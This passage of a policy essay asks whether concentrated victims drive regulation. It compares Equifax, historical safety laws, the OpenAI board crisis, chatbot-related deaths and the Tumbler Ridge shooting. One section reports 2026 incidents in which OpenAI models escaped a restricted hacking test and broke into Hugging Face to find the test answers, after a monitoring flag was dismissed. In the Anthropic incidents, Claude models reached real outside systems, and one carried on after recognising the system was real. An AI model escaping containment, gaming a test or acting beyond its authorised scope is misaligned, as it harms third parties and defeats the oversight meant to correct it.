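The credit bureau Equifax announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers, on about 143 million Americans, a figure it later raised to 147 million. The victims could be identified from the stolen files, but few of them could prove a large loss. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and the data never openly appeared for sale, so the harm was diffuse. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million, but so many people claimed the advertised $125 in cash that most received far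 less.

Congress held hearings, and Equifax's chief executive resigned, but no general law on data security followed. Seven weeks after the announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to scrap a new federal rule that would have made it easier for customers to sue financial companies as a group. In May 2018 Congress did make it free to freeze a credit file, which stops thieves from opening accounts in someone else's name. The same law loosened the Dodd–Frank rules for mid-sized banks.

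Congress was still debating a national privacy law in 2026, a standard that Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* calls "long-elusive". In June a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, which would create the first nationwide framework for consumer privacy, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). By then 22 states had passed their own privacy laws, and critics said the federal bill would weaken the stronger ones. Congress was also considering stronger consumer rights over financial data, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There’s a Catch* (2026). A law passed now would come more than nine years after the Equifax breach, and it would be hard to credit the breach's victims for it.

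### What separates the cases

The table shows how long each reform took from the event that prompted it, or how long people had waited by early December 2026.

| | Law followed | No comparable federal law yet |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated victims** | *Moselle*, 1838 (10 weeks)<br>*Henry Clay*, 1852 (33 days)<br>*Sultana*, 1865 (almost 6 years)<br>Enron, 2001 (8 months)<br>737 MAX, second crash, 2019 (21 months) | East Palestine, 2023 (3 years 10 months) |
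| **No concentrated victims** | Tainted meat, 1906 (4 months)<br>Foreign bribery, 1976 report (19 months)<br>Three Mile Island, 1979 (15 months)<br>Ozone hole, 1985 (28 months) | Equifax, 2017 (over 9 years) |

Foreign bribery alone refutes the claim that a major law needs victims, and the ozone treaty supports the same conclusion. East Palestine shows that a bill can be ready, have bipartisan support and sympathetic victims, and still not pass for years.

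The table only slightly supports the idea that laws come sooner when there are concentrated victims. Among the laws that passed, the median delay was eight months with concentrated victims and 17 months without them. But there are only nine such cases, and the result depends on when the clock starts. The ozone treaty took 13 years if counted from Molina and Rowland's warning, and the steamboat law took more than 20 if counted from the first boiler explosions.

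Having a proposal ready helps, but it doesn't distinguish successful reforms from failed ones. Levitt's plan for auditors was ready before Enron, but Deluzio's bill was ready too, and members of Congress had been introducing data security bills for years before the Equifax breach.

The industry's position distinguishes these cases better. By the time Congress acted, the meatpackers wanted inspection, DuPont wanted a treaty, Boeing wanted its planes back in the air, and the accountants had stopped lobbying. The railways never stopped lobbying. One possible reason is that a meatpacker or an airline loses customers when the public is frightened, whereas a railway's customers are the companies whose goods it carries. Similarly, Equifax sells credit reports mainly to lenders, and the people whose data it lost could not take their business elsewhere. If so, public fear matters most when the people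 who are afraid can also stop buying from the industry.

Cost probably matters as well. Taxpayers paid for meat inspection, and replacing CFCs cost less than producers had feared. A railway, by contrast, has to pay a second crew member on every trip. The bribery law fits this explanation less well, because Congress passed it even though companies complained that they would lose foreign contracts. Most of those companies, however, would have found it hard to argue publicly that they should be allowed to pay bribes.

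An existing regulator can make a new law less necessary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rewrite its rules within months, without a vote in Congress. After the Equifax breach, no federal agency had comparable authority over how companies in general protect personal data. The Federal Trade Commission could sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually couldn't fine them for a first offence.

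Some of the difference may be due to lucky timing. The aircraft law passed because it was part of a spending bill that Congress had to pass that December. The rail bill's supporters attached it to a highway bill that Congress could postpone.

### Why a list of laws cannot show that victims caused them

Lists like Coffee's are compiled by starting from the laws and looking back for a crash. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome the study is supposed to explain. Suppose that over a century there are 400 alarming events with concentrated victims and 100 without, and that a law follows 10 per cent of each kind. A list of the resulting 50 laws would show 40 that followed events with concentrated victims, even though such victims made a law no more likely.

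| | Events | Laws that followed | Share followed by a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated victims | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| No concentrated victims | 100 | 10 | 10% |

In this example, victims made no difference to whether a law followed. They preceded 80 per cent of the 50 laws only because most of the events had victims. A historian who studied only the laws might conclude that victims were the main cause. To see the error, the historian would need to know about the 450 events that no law followed, and few people write books about those events.

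The comparison of real cases has the same weakness. Nine of its 11 events led to laws, which can't be typical. Equifax is the only case in its cell, which should probably be the fullest, because most frightening events that hurt nobody badly are soon forgotten. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The regulator tightened inspections, but the discovery led to no major law, and few people outside the industry remember it. East Palestine is well known partly because its bill has stalled, so it too was chosen by its outcome.

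A counterexample like the bribery law can disprove an absolute claim even if it comes from a badly chosen list, but such a list can't show how much victims raise the chance of a law.

Comparing similar events within one industry helps a little. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same aircraft, fault and regulator, and the second had the larger effect although it killed fewer people. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the death toll, because the second crash added to the first one's toll and killed more Americans.

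A better study would start with the events. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates fatal crashes and some near misses in American transport, often recommends specific changes. A researcher could take every such investigation over several decades and compare how often and how soon Congress or a regulator adopted the recommendations, depending on whether anyone had died. The board chooses which near misses to investigate and tends to pick the most alarming, so the researcher would also need to compare events that could have done similar harm.

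## Who lost in the OpenAI board crisis and the 2026 containment failures

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, many employees had a large part of their wealth at risk. They owned stakes in OpenAI, which they could not sell on a stock exchange because the company was private. A group of investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, planned to buy some of those stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt.

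Outside investors had more money at risk. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, reported during the crisis that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Neither Microsoft nor the other large investors had any power on the board, and its decision surprised them. But they had accepted unusual terms. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI advised investors on its website to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Microsoft and others agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment.

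Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Olson's theory would predict this, because the employees were few, had a lot at stake and already worked together. They also had a quicker remedy than a new law, since the board could undo the damage by bringing Altman back. Enron's employees had no such remedy, because the company was already bankrupt when they went to Washington.

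Altman agreed to return five days after his dismissal, which prevented almost all of the financial losses. The share sale went ahead early in 2024 at a valuation of at least $80 billion. Microsoft's shares fell by 1.7 per cent on the day of the dismissal and had more than recovered by Monday's close. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested.

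Even if Altman had not returned, the crisis would have produced few victims like Janice Farmer, the Enron retiree. OpenAI's investors might have lost billions, but they were mostly venture capital firms and Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies. The employees would have lost a fortune on paper but moved to well-paid jobs at Microsoft.

### What the board's defenders say the public lost

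The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and the former directors have defended dismissing Altman on those grounds. *Amoral Drift* quotes one of them as saying the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left, and the replacements for those who had focused on safety came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry. On this view, the public lost a board that was willing to put safety ahead of profit.

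*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI's structure guarded against the wrong people. It kept ordinary shareholders from controlling the board, but it gave a share of future profits to employees and Microsoft, and OpenAI could not operate without either. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push AI companies towards profit as strongly as shareholders would. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the former directors, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make money, and that governments had to regulate them.

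Others doubt that the crisis was about safety. According to MacLellan, OpenAI told its staff that weekend that the dismissal had nothing to do with its safety practices and followed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the distinction between safety and communication matters less, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive's account cannot check whether the company is being careful.

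It is also unclear how much the public had to lose. The old board used its greatest power once, to dismiss Altman, and the employees and Microsoft got the decision reversed within a week. A board that weak might not have been able to stop a dangerous project either. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor whom MacLellan interviewed, thought the directors might have been right to dismiss Altman but did it so badly that they put their own mission at risk.

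Any loss to the public was spread across many people, lay in the future, and was nearly impossible to sue over. *Amoral Drift* notes that usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties, so the people OpenAI's mission was meant to benefit had no claim of their own.

### What the escaped models did

The containment failures of summer 2026 had victims outside the companies responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped a restricted environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, and had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July.

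The damage was small for such an alarming event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials its services use to log in. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild some systems and advised users to replace their access keys. According to Forlini's account of the company's later technical report, most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, and it only simulated the destructive ones.

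OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data. It saw no evidence of wider harm to those services. OpenAI had to pay for a long investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) estimates that the computing alone cost $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have diverted some of that computing from existing research. The company also said it was slowing its research to improve security.

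OpenAI might have prevented the intrusion. According to its later report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, 12 days before the intrusion began. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. The incident was an AI governance crisis as well as a technical failure because people at the company misjudged a warning.

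OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that in the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another, a model published harmful software that ended up on 15 real computers. In the third, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

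On 27 July, Anthropic told the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third. All three could be named and counted, as concentrated victims can, but the losses were apparently so small that the two learned of them from the company responsible, and victims cannot campaign over a harm they have not noticed.

All these incidents were near misses, and Toner had hoped that near misses might be enough to prompt regulation. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), she called on OpenAI to publish much more about what had happened and wanted to know how AI companies use their own models internally before releasing them.

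### How Hugging Face behaved

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not treat OpenAI as an enemy. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News (*Transcript*, 2026) that companies have to report such attacks. He compared the failure to a dishwasher that leaks because somebody used the wrong product, and said that engineers sometimes make mistakes. OpenAI's announcement quoted him thanking OpenAI for its collaboration.

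According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to give $100 million worth of computing power to people building cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, and Hugging Face had not sued.

Delangue also used the incident to argue for policies. He told CBS that companies should have to disclose attacks by AI agents, and that these attacks must remain illegal so that the companies behind the agents are accountable. But when asked about a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI models, he replied that limiting progress was not the answer. He preferred open models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face had needed one to investigate the attack because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests.

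Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so Delangue's proposal helped the company as well as, if he is right, the public. In Kingdon's terms, Delangue was a policy entrepreneur who had a solution before the problem arose. Enron's former employees had nothing left to gain from Enron's goodwill, whereas Hugging Face operates in the same industry as OpenAI and accepted OpenAI's help with security after the incident.

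It would be hard to present Hugging Face as a ruined victim. On 3 September, seven weeks after the attack, the AI chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $12.9 billion, up from a valuation of $4.5 billion in 2023. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, suspects that publicity from the hack helped, but that is a guess, and Nvidia had been interested for years.

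### Whether a hospital would have changed the response

Some people in AI safety think the incident would have had a much greater effect if the victim had been somebody else. They reason that governments accept the burdens of strict rules only when the public has felt the problem. Britain passed its Clean Air Act after the Great Smog of 1952, and the United States tightened its drug laws after the thalidomide scandal. By contrast, Congress has not required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders for dangerous viruses. The industry supports such a law, but no recent attack has made it seem urgent. Advocates of this view consider the ozone treaty a partial exception, which they attribute mainly to affordable substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

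By this argument, people worry more about a data centre near their home than about an escaped model because they experience only the data centre. When one AI company's agent breaks into another AI company, most people see it as the industry's own affair. Most other institutions would have sued OpenAI, which would have kept the story in the news and produced a court ruling on who was responsible. If the agent had hit a hospital, airport, government agency or other widely used service and caused people even a little trouble, they would have taken it personally. The public would then have demanded rules on transparency, incident reporting, control of AI systems and liability, and probably more.

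The Engagious focus groups partly support this, since most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, and it had plainly not affected their lives. But it horrified many of them even though the victim was an AI company. The incident may therefore have lacked publicity, which a hospital would have attracted, rather than sympathy for its victim.

The historical examples are also weaker evidence that ruined victims drove reform than they appear. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where a government reviewer had refused to approve the drug. For most Americans it was a near miss, and Congress passed the stricter law within three months of the press reporting her role. The Americans who felt the problem were mostly parents who realised it could have happened to them.

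Earlier computer failures provide a more direct test:

| Event | Who felt it | What followed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | Drivers on the East Coast, after criminals' ransomware led the company to shut a major fuel pipeline for six days | New security rules for pipelines within three weeks; a law on incident reporting after ten months |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Patients, pharmacies and hospitals, after criminals disabled a firm that processes medical payments and stole data on about 190 million people | Hearings, and bills on security standards that expired with that Congress |
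| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Hospitals, airlines and government offices, after a faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million computers | A hearing and lawsuits, but no federal law |

Colonial Pipeline is the best evidence for the argument. The attack inconvenienced many people but seriously hurt few of them. The law that followed required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents, which is one of the demands that AI safety advocates expect. But other events contributed. Hackers had broken into several federal agencies through SolarWinds software not long before, and Congress passed the law weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when lawmakers feared Russian cyberattacks. As with the aircraft law after the 737 MAX crashes, supporters attached it to a large spending bill.

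The CrowdStrike outage is the best evidence against the argument that concentrated victims drive reform. A technology company's mistake hit hospitals, airports and government agencies on the same day. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued for roughly $500 million in losses. The outage met almost all of the argument's conditions, including a victim willing to go to court, and Congress still passed no law. A defender could reply that people fear software that breaks into computers on its own more than a faulty update. That may be so, but then reform would depend partly on how frightening the AI's behaviour is, not only on whether there is a victim.

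The argument also changes both the victim and the amount of harm. Suppose an agent had entered a hospital's network, read some internal files and left everything running, as happened at Hugging Face. American healthcare organisations already report more than 700 large data breaches a year, and few make national news. An AI agent's involvement would have made this one more newsworthy, but patients would not have felt any effects. If the agent had instead shut down an emergency department, the harm would have been far worse than anything that happened in July, and a stronger response would be unsurprising.

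A different victim would probably have brought more publicity, a lawsuit and quicker action by the relevant regulator. The Colonial Pipeline case suggests that a reporting law might have followed within a year. The other two cases make it doubtful that Congress would have gone much further. Even with Hugging Face as the victim, two members of the House introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

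### How far savers are exposed to AI companies

In 2023, a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt few ordinary savers directly. By December 2026, several leading AI developers had public shareholders, and many Americans owned part of them through retirement accounts without having chosen to.

| Developer | Who can own shares | How retirement savings are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Anyone, for many years | Through most broad American share funds |
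| xAI, part of the rocket company SpaceX | Anyone, since June 2026 | Through funds that track the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies |
| Anthropic | Anyone, since 19 November 2026 | Through Nasdaq-100 funds from 21 December, and through stakes held by Google and Amazon |
| OpenAI | Private investors and staff | Mostly through Microsoft's stake |

Anthropic's listing, the largest ever, raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, rose until the company was worth more than $2 trillion, and fell to around $95 by early afternoon. Anyone who bought at the opening price had by then lost about 15 per cent on paper, although nobody had done anything wrong. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20 per cent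 of the shares on offer for individual investors.

At a value of $2 trillion, a 3 per cent fall would cost shareholders $60 billion, about as much as Enron's investors lost. But the loss would be spread much more thinly. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that products tracking the index hold more than $800 billion. If they buy $6 billion of Anthropic shares, those shares will make up about 0.75 per cent of their assets. Someone with $100,000 in such a fund would own about $750 of Anthropic and could lose no more than that if the company failed. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*, cites a JPMorgan forecast of more than $12 billion in purchases, which would raise that holding to about $1,500. By contrast, Enron's retirement plan held $62,000 of every $100,000 in Enron stock.

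Many savers will own even less. A large share of retirement money follows the S&P 500, which has stricter entry rules. One of those rules could keep Anthropic out for at least 12 months, according to Terzo (2026) in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*. Another criterion is a record of profits, and Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because of an accounting charge.

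AI companies' employees are closer to Enron's, because their pay and their wealth depend on the same company. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who sold only that much would still lose heavily if the company collapsed. But employees received these shares on top of a salary, often a very high one, and few people would sympathise with them as they did with a retired pipeline worker who had lost his life savings.

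Anthropic's finances carry large risks. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), a securities filing of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months from October 2026, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic had access to $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit, so it was in no immediate danger, but it needs its revenue to keep growing.

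Anthropic published its commitments before selling shares to the public, so if the gamble failed, shareholders would lose money on a risk they could have read about. They would have less reason to feel cheated than investors in Enron, whose executives hid its debts.

A fall in all AI-related shares would hurt savers more than one company's failure, because the big technology companies make up much of ordinary share funds. Such a fall would resemble the summer of 2002, and Romano and Banner would expect Congress to be more willing to act after it. But falling prices alone were not enough to bring reform after the technology crash of 2000, so an investor-led AI law would most likely follow a crash combined with evidence that a company had deceived people.

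### When shareholders lose and when safety does

A law of that kind might do little about dangerous AI, because a company can be honest with its investors and still take risks with everyone else. For example, according to 吕, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that future models may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy at which AI makes research advance about twice as fast as it did between 2018 and 2024. 吕 adds that safety work might then fail to keep up. Securities law requires a company to disclose such a serious risk to investors, but disclosing it does not oblige the company to slow down.

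Shareholders may also profit from the danger. Anthropic's trustees choose most of its board and are supposed to protect its mission. *Amoral Drift* points out that the people who can sue the trustees include large shareholders, who would presumably not do so over a strategy that was unsafe but profitable. Safety measures can cost shareholders money in the short term, as when OpenAI slowed its research after the July incident.

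Investors do sometimes act on safety, though late, as Boeing's did. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its planes. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million and a promise to appoint a director with aviation safety experience. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors about the plane. That money went into a Fair Fund for investors, not to the families of the 346 people who died. Both cases came after the crashes had driven down the share price.

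The difference also appears in the rules on cyberattacks. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that makes listed companies report a cybersecurity incident within four working days of deciding that it is important to investors. The rule concerns threats to the company's own systems and data, so if a listed AI developer's model broke into a hospital, the harm to the hospital would not by itself require a report. And an investigation costing $15 million might not be important to investors in a company worth more than $1 trillion.

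## AI harms that do have named victims

The OpenAI board fight and the containment failures ruined nobody, but some uses of AI have hurt people whom lawmakers know by name. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of her and several friends into fake nudes, which spread on Snapchat. The same month, Francesca Mani, a 14-year-old in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys at her school had done much the same to her and other girls.

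### A law against sexual deepfakes

Berry's mother spent almost nine months trying to get Snapchat to take the pictures down. The company did so only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted it. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and both girls campaigned for it.

The Senate passed the bill that December without objection. Congressional leaders then put it in a year-end spending bill, the same kind of bill that had included the aircraft law after the 737 MAX crashes, but the spending deal collapsed and the House never voted on it. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, again without objection, and Melania Trump, the president's wife, held an event to support it. The House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19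 months after the pictures of Berry appeared.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without consent, whether genuine or made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't.

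The removal rule deals directly with what happened to Berry's mother, so these victims got much closer to the law they wanted than Enron's employees did. Parts of the law were older than the scandal, though. Members of Congress had been introducing bills against posting intimate images without consent since 2016, and most states had already outlawed it.

The law was also easy for technology companies to accept. It mainly targets individuals who post images, and it placed no duties on the makers of apps that generate fake nudes. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap all supported it. Websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal systems, so the removal requirement was not yet in force in January 2026, when people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs.

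### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

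Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025, as did Raine's father, Matthew. The companies responded faster than Congress. OpenAI launched parental controls later that month, and Character.AI announced in October that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

California acted next. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and few members of either house voted against it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, almost 20 months after Setzer's death but less than a year after his mother made it widely known. According to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), chatbot providers must now tell users that they are talking to AI, watch for signs of suicidal thinking, direct people to help,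 and filter sexually explicit content for minors. Families can sue companies that break the law.

Legislators weakened SB 243 before passing it. An early version required regular outside audits and banned reward features designed to keep people chatting, but the final law does neither. Some children's groups withdrew their support. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots because he thought it might keep minors from using them altogether.

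Washington later passed a similar law, and its sponsor, Lisa Callan, said that "lives are being lost, so we have to act". In June 2026 the New York legislature voted unanimously to bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots by August. PYMNTS gives 464 since 2025, but includes bills on AI in areas such as healthcare. Either number shows how widely the deaths have caught legislators' attention, though bills are easy to introduce and most never become law.

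The accountants stayed silent in July 2002, but technology companies are trying to shape the state rules so that some of their main products are exempt (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). The same article tells the story of Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. A state can therefore pass a law in response to a death like Juliana's and still leave out some of the chatbots that children use most.

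### Why Congress had not finished a law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the parents testified. It would restrict AI companions for minors, make it a crime to offer children sexually explicit chatbots and require chatbot companies to check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026.

By then Congress had to choose between the bill and several rivals. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, relies on parental controls. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff announced another framework on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Five weeks later Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted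 introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). All these bills had support from both parties, so the competition differed from the one DeLeo and colleagues describe after school shootings, where opponents flood the debate to stop one another.

The House acted first, passing the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill therefore needed 256 votes and passed with 11 to spare. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, describes it as the first vote by the full House on children's online safety. Most of the package concerns social media, but it would also require parental controls for chatbots and stop them from posing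 as licensed professionals.

The Senate's main alternative, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), predates the chatbot deaths. Senators first introduced it in 2022, after parents and a former Facebook employee accused social media companies of harming teenagers. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it.

The House and Senate disagree about a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The Senate bill would put this duty on social media platforms for harms that include eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that the House bill would instead require "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling. The House list leaves out depression and anxiety,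 two of the harms bereaved parents complain about most often.

Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the House bill would let companies escape lawsuits like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House deal, replied that the bill sets only a minimum and that states could still impose their own duty of care. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House bill. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, called it an improvement on the Senate's version but thought both would violate the First Amendment.

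On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package of four bills. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the package would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, notes that the vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor but the two chambers would still have to settle their differences. By early December no full Senate vote had been reported, and any bill that Congress doesn't finish by 3 January expires.

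Both packages contain parental controls for chatbots, so the two chambers roughly agree on the AI provisions. Those provisions are stuck because they are bundled with social media provisions that the chambers dispute. East Palestine's rail bill had a similar problem as part of the highway bill.

In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering to back KOSA and other measures if Congress would also block state AI laws (preemption). Under that deal, parents who had campaigned for children's safety could help pass a law that cancelled states' other AI rules. The victims were already visible when Congress failed to agree, since campaigners had displayed the faces of 50 dead children on giant model smartphones in Los Angeles in February.

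### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its monitoring tools flagged conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had discussed telling the Canadian police. OpenAI said it had decided against this because the conversations did not meet its reporting threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

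Tumbler Ridge is the clearest case so far of a single event that produced concentrated victims and involved an AI company's own decision. Staff also misjudged a warning in the Hugging Face incident five months later, but nobody was hurt. It is uncertain whether a call from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from the home but later returned them.

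Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, exactly four months after the shooting (Government of Canada, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*). Much of the idea was older. An earlier online harms bill, which had no separate rules for chatbots, had expired in January 2025. The blogger arcanistzed writes in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem* that the shooting appears to have had a major influence on the new bill, and notes that ministers met OpenAI afterwards and hinted at legislation. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill. The shooting most likely changed an existing plan, as WorldCom did with Sarbanes's bill.

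Some of the chatbot rules closely match the case. Companies would have to explain when they report a user who intends to hurt someone, according to *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having accounts on social media services*. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police. The guidelines could set a lower threshold than the one OpenAI used in 2025, but the company would still have to judge each conversation. A lower threshold would also mean more police visits to people who were only venting or writing fiction.

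In June, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, a more serious accusation than a failure to call the police. Sharma then asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety that autumn, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new one.

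The shooting had not led to a law by early December. The House of Commons debated the bill in October, and at least 16 hours of committee hearings started in the week of 16 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). The committee will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. The regulator would then take about 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). If Parliament passed the bill early in 2027, the regulator would start work about two and a half years after the shooting. OpenAI has told the government that it is strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police.

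### Neighbours of data centres

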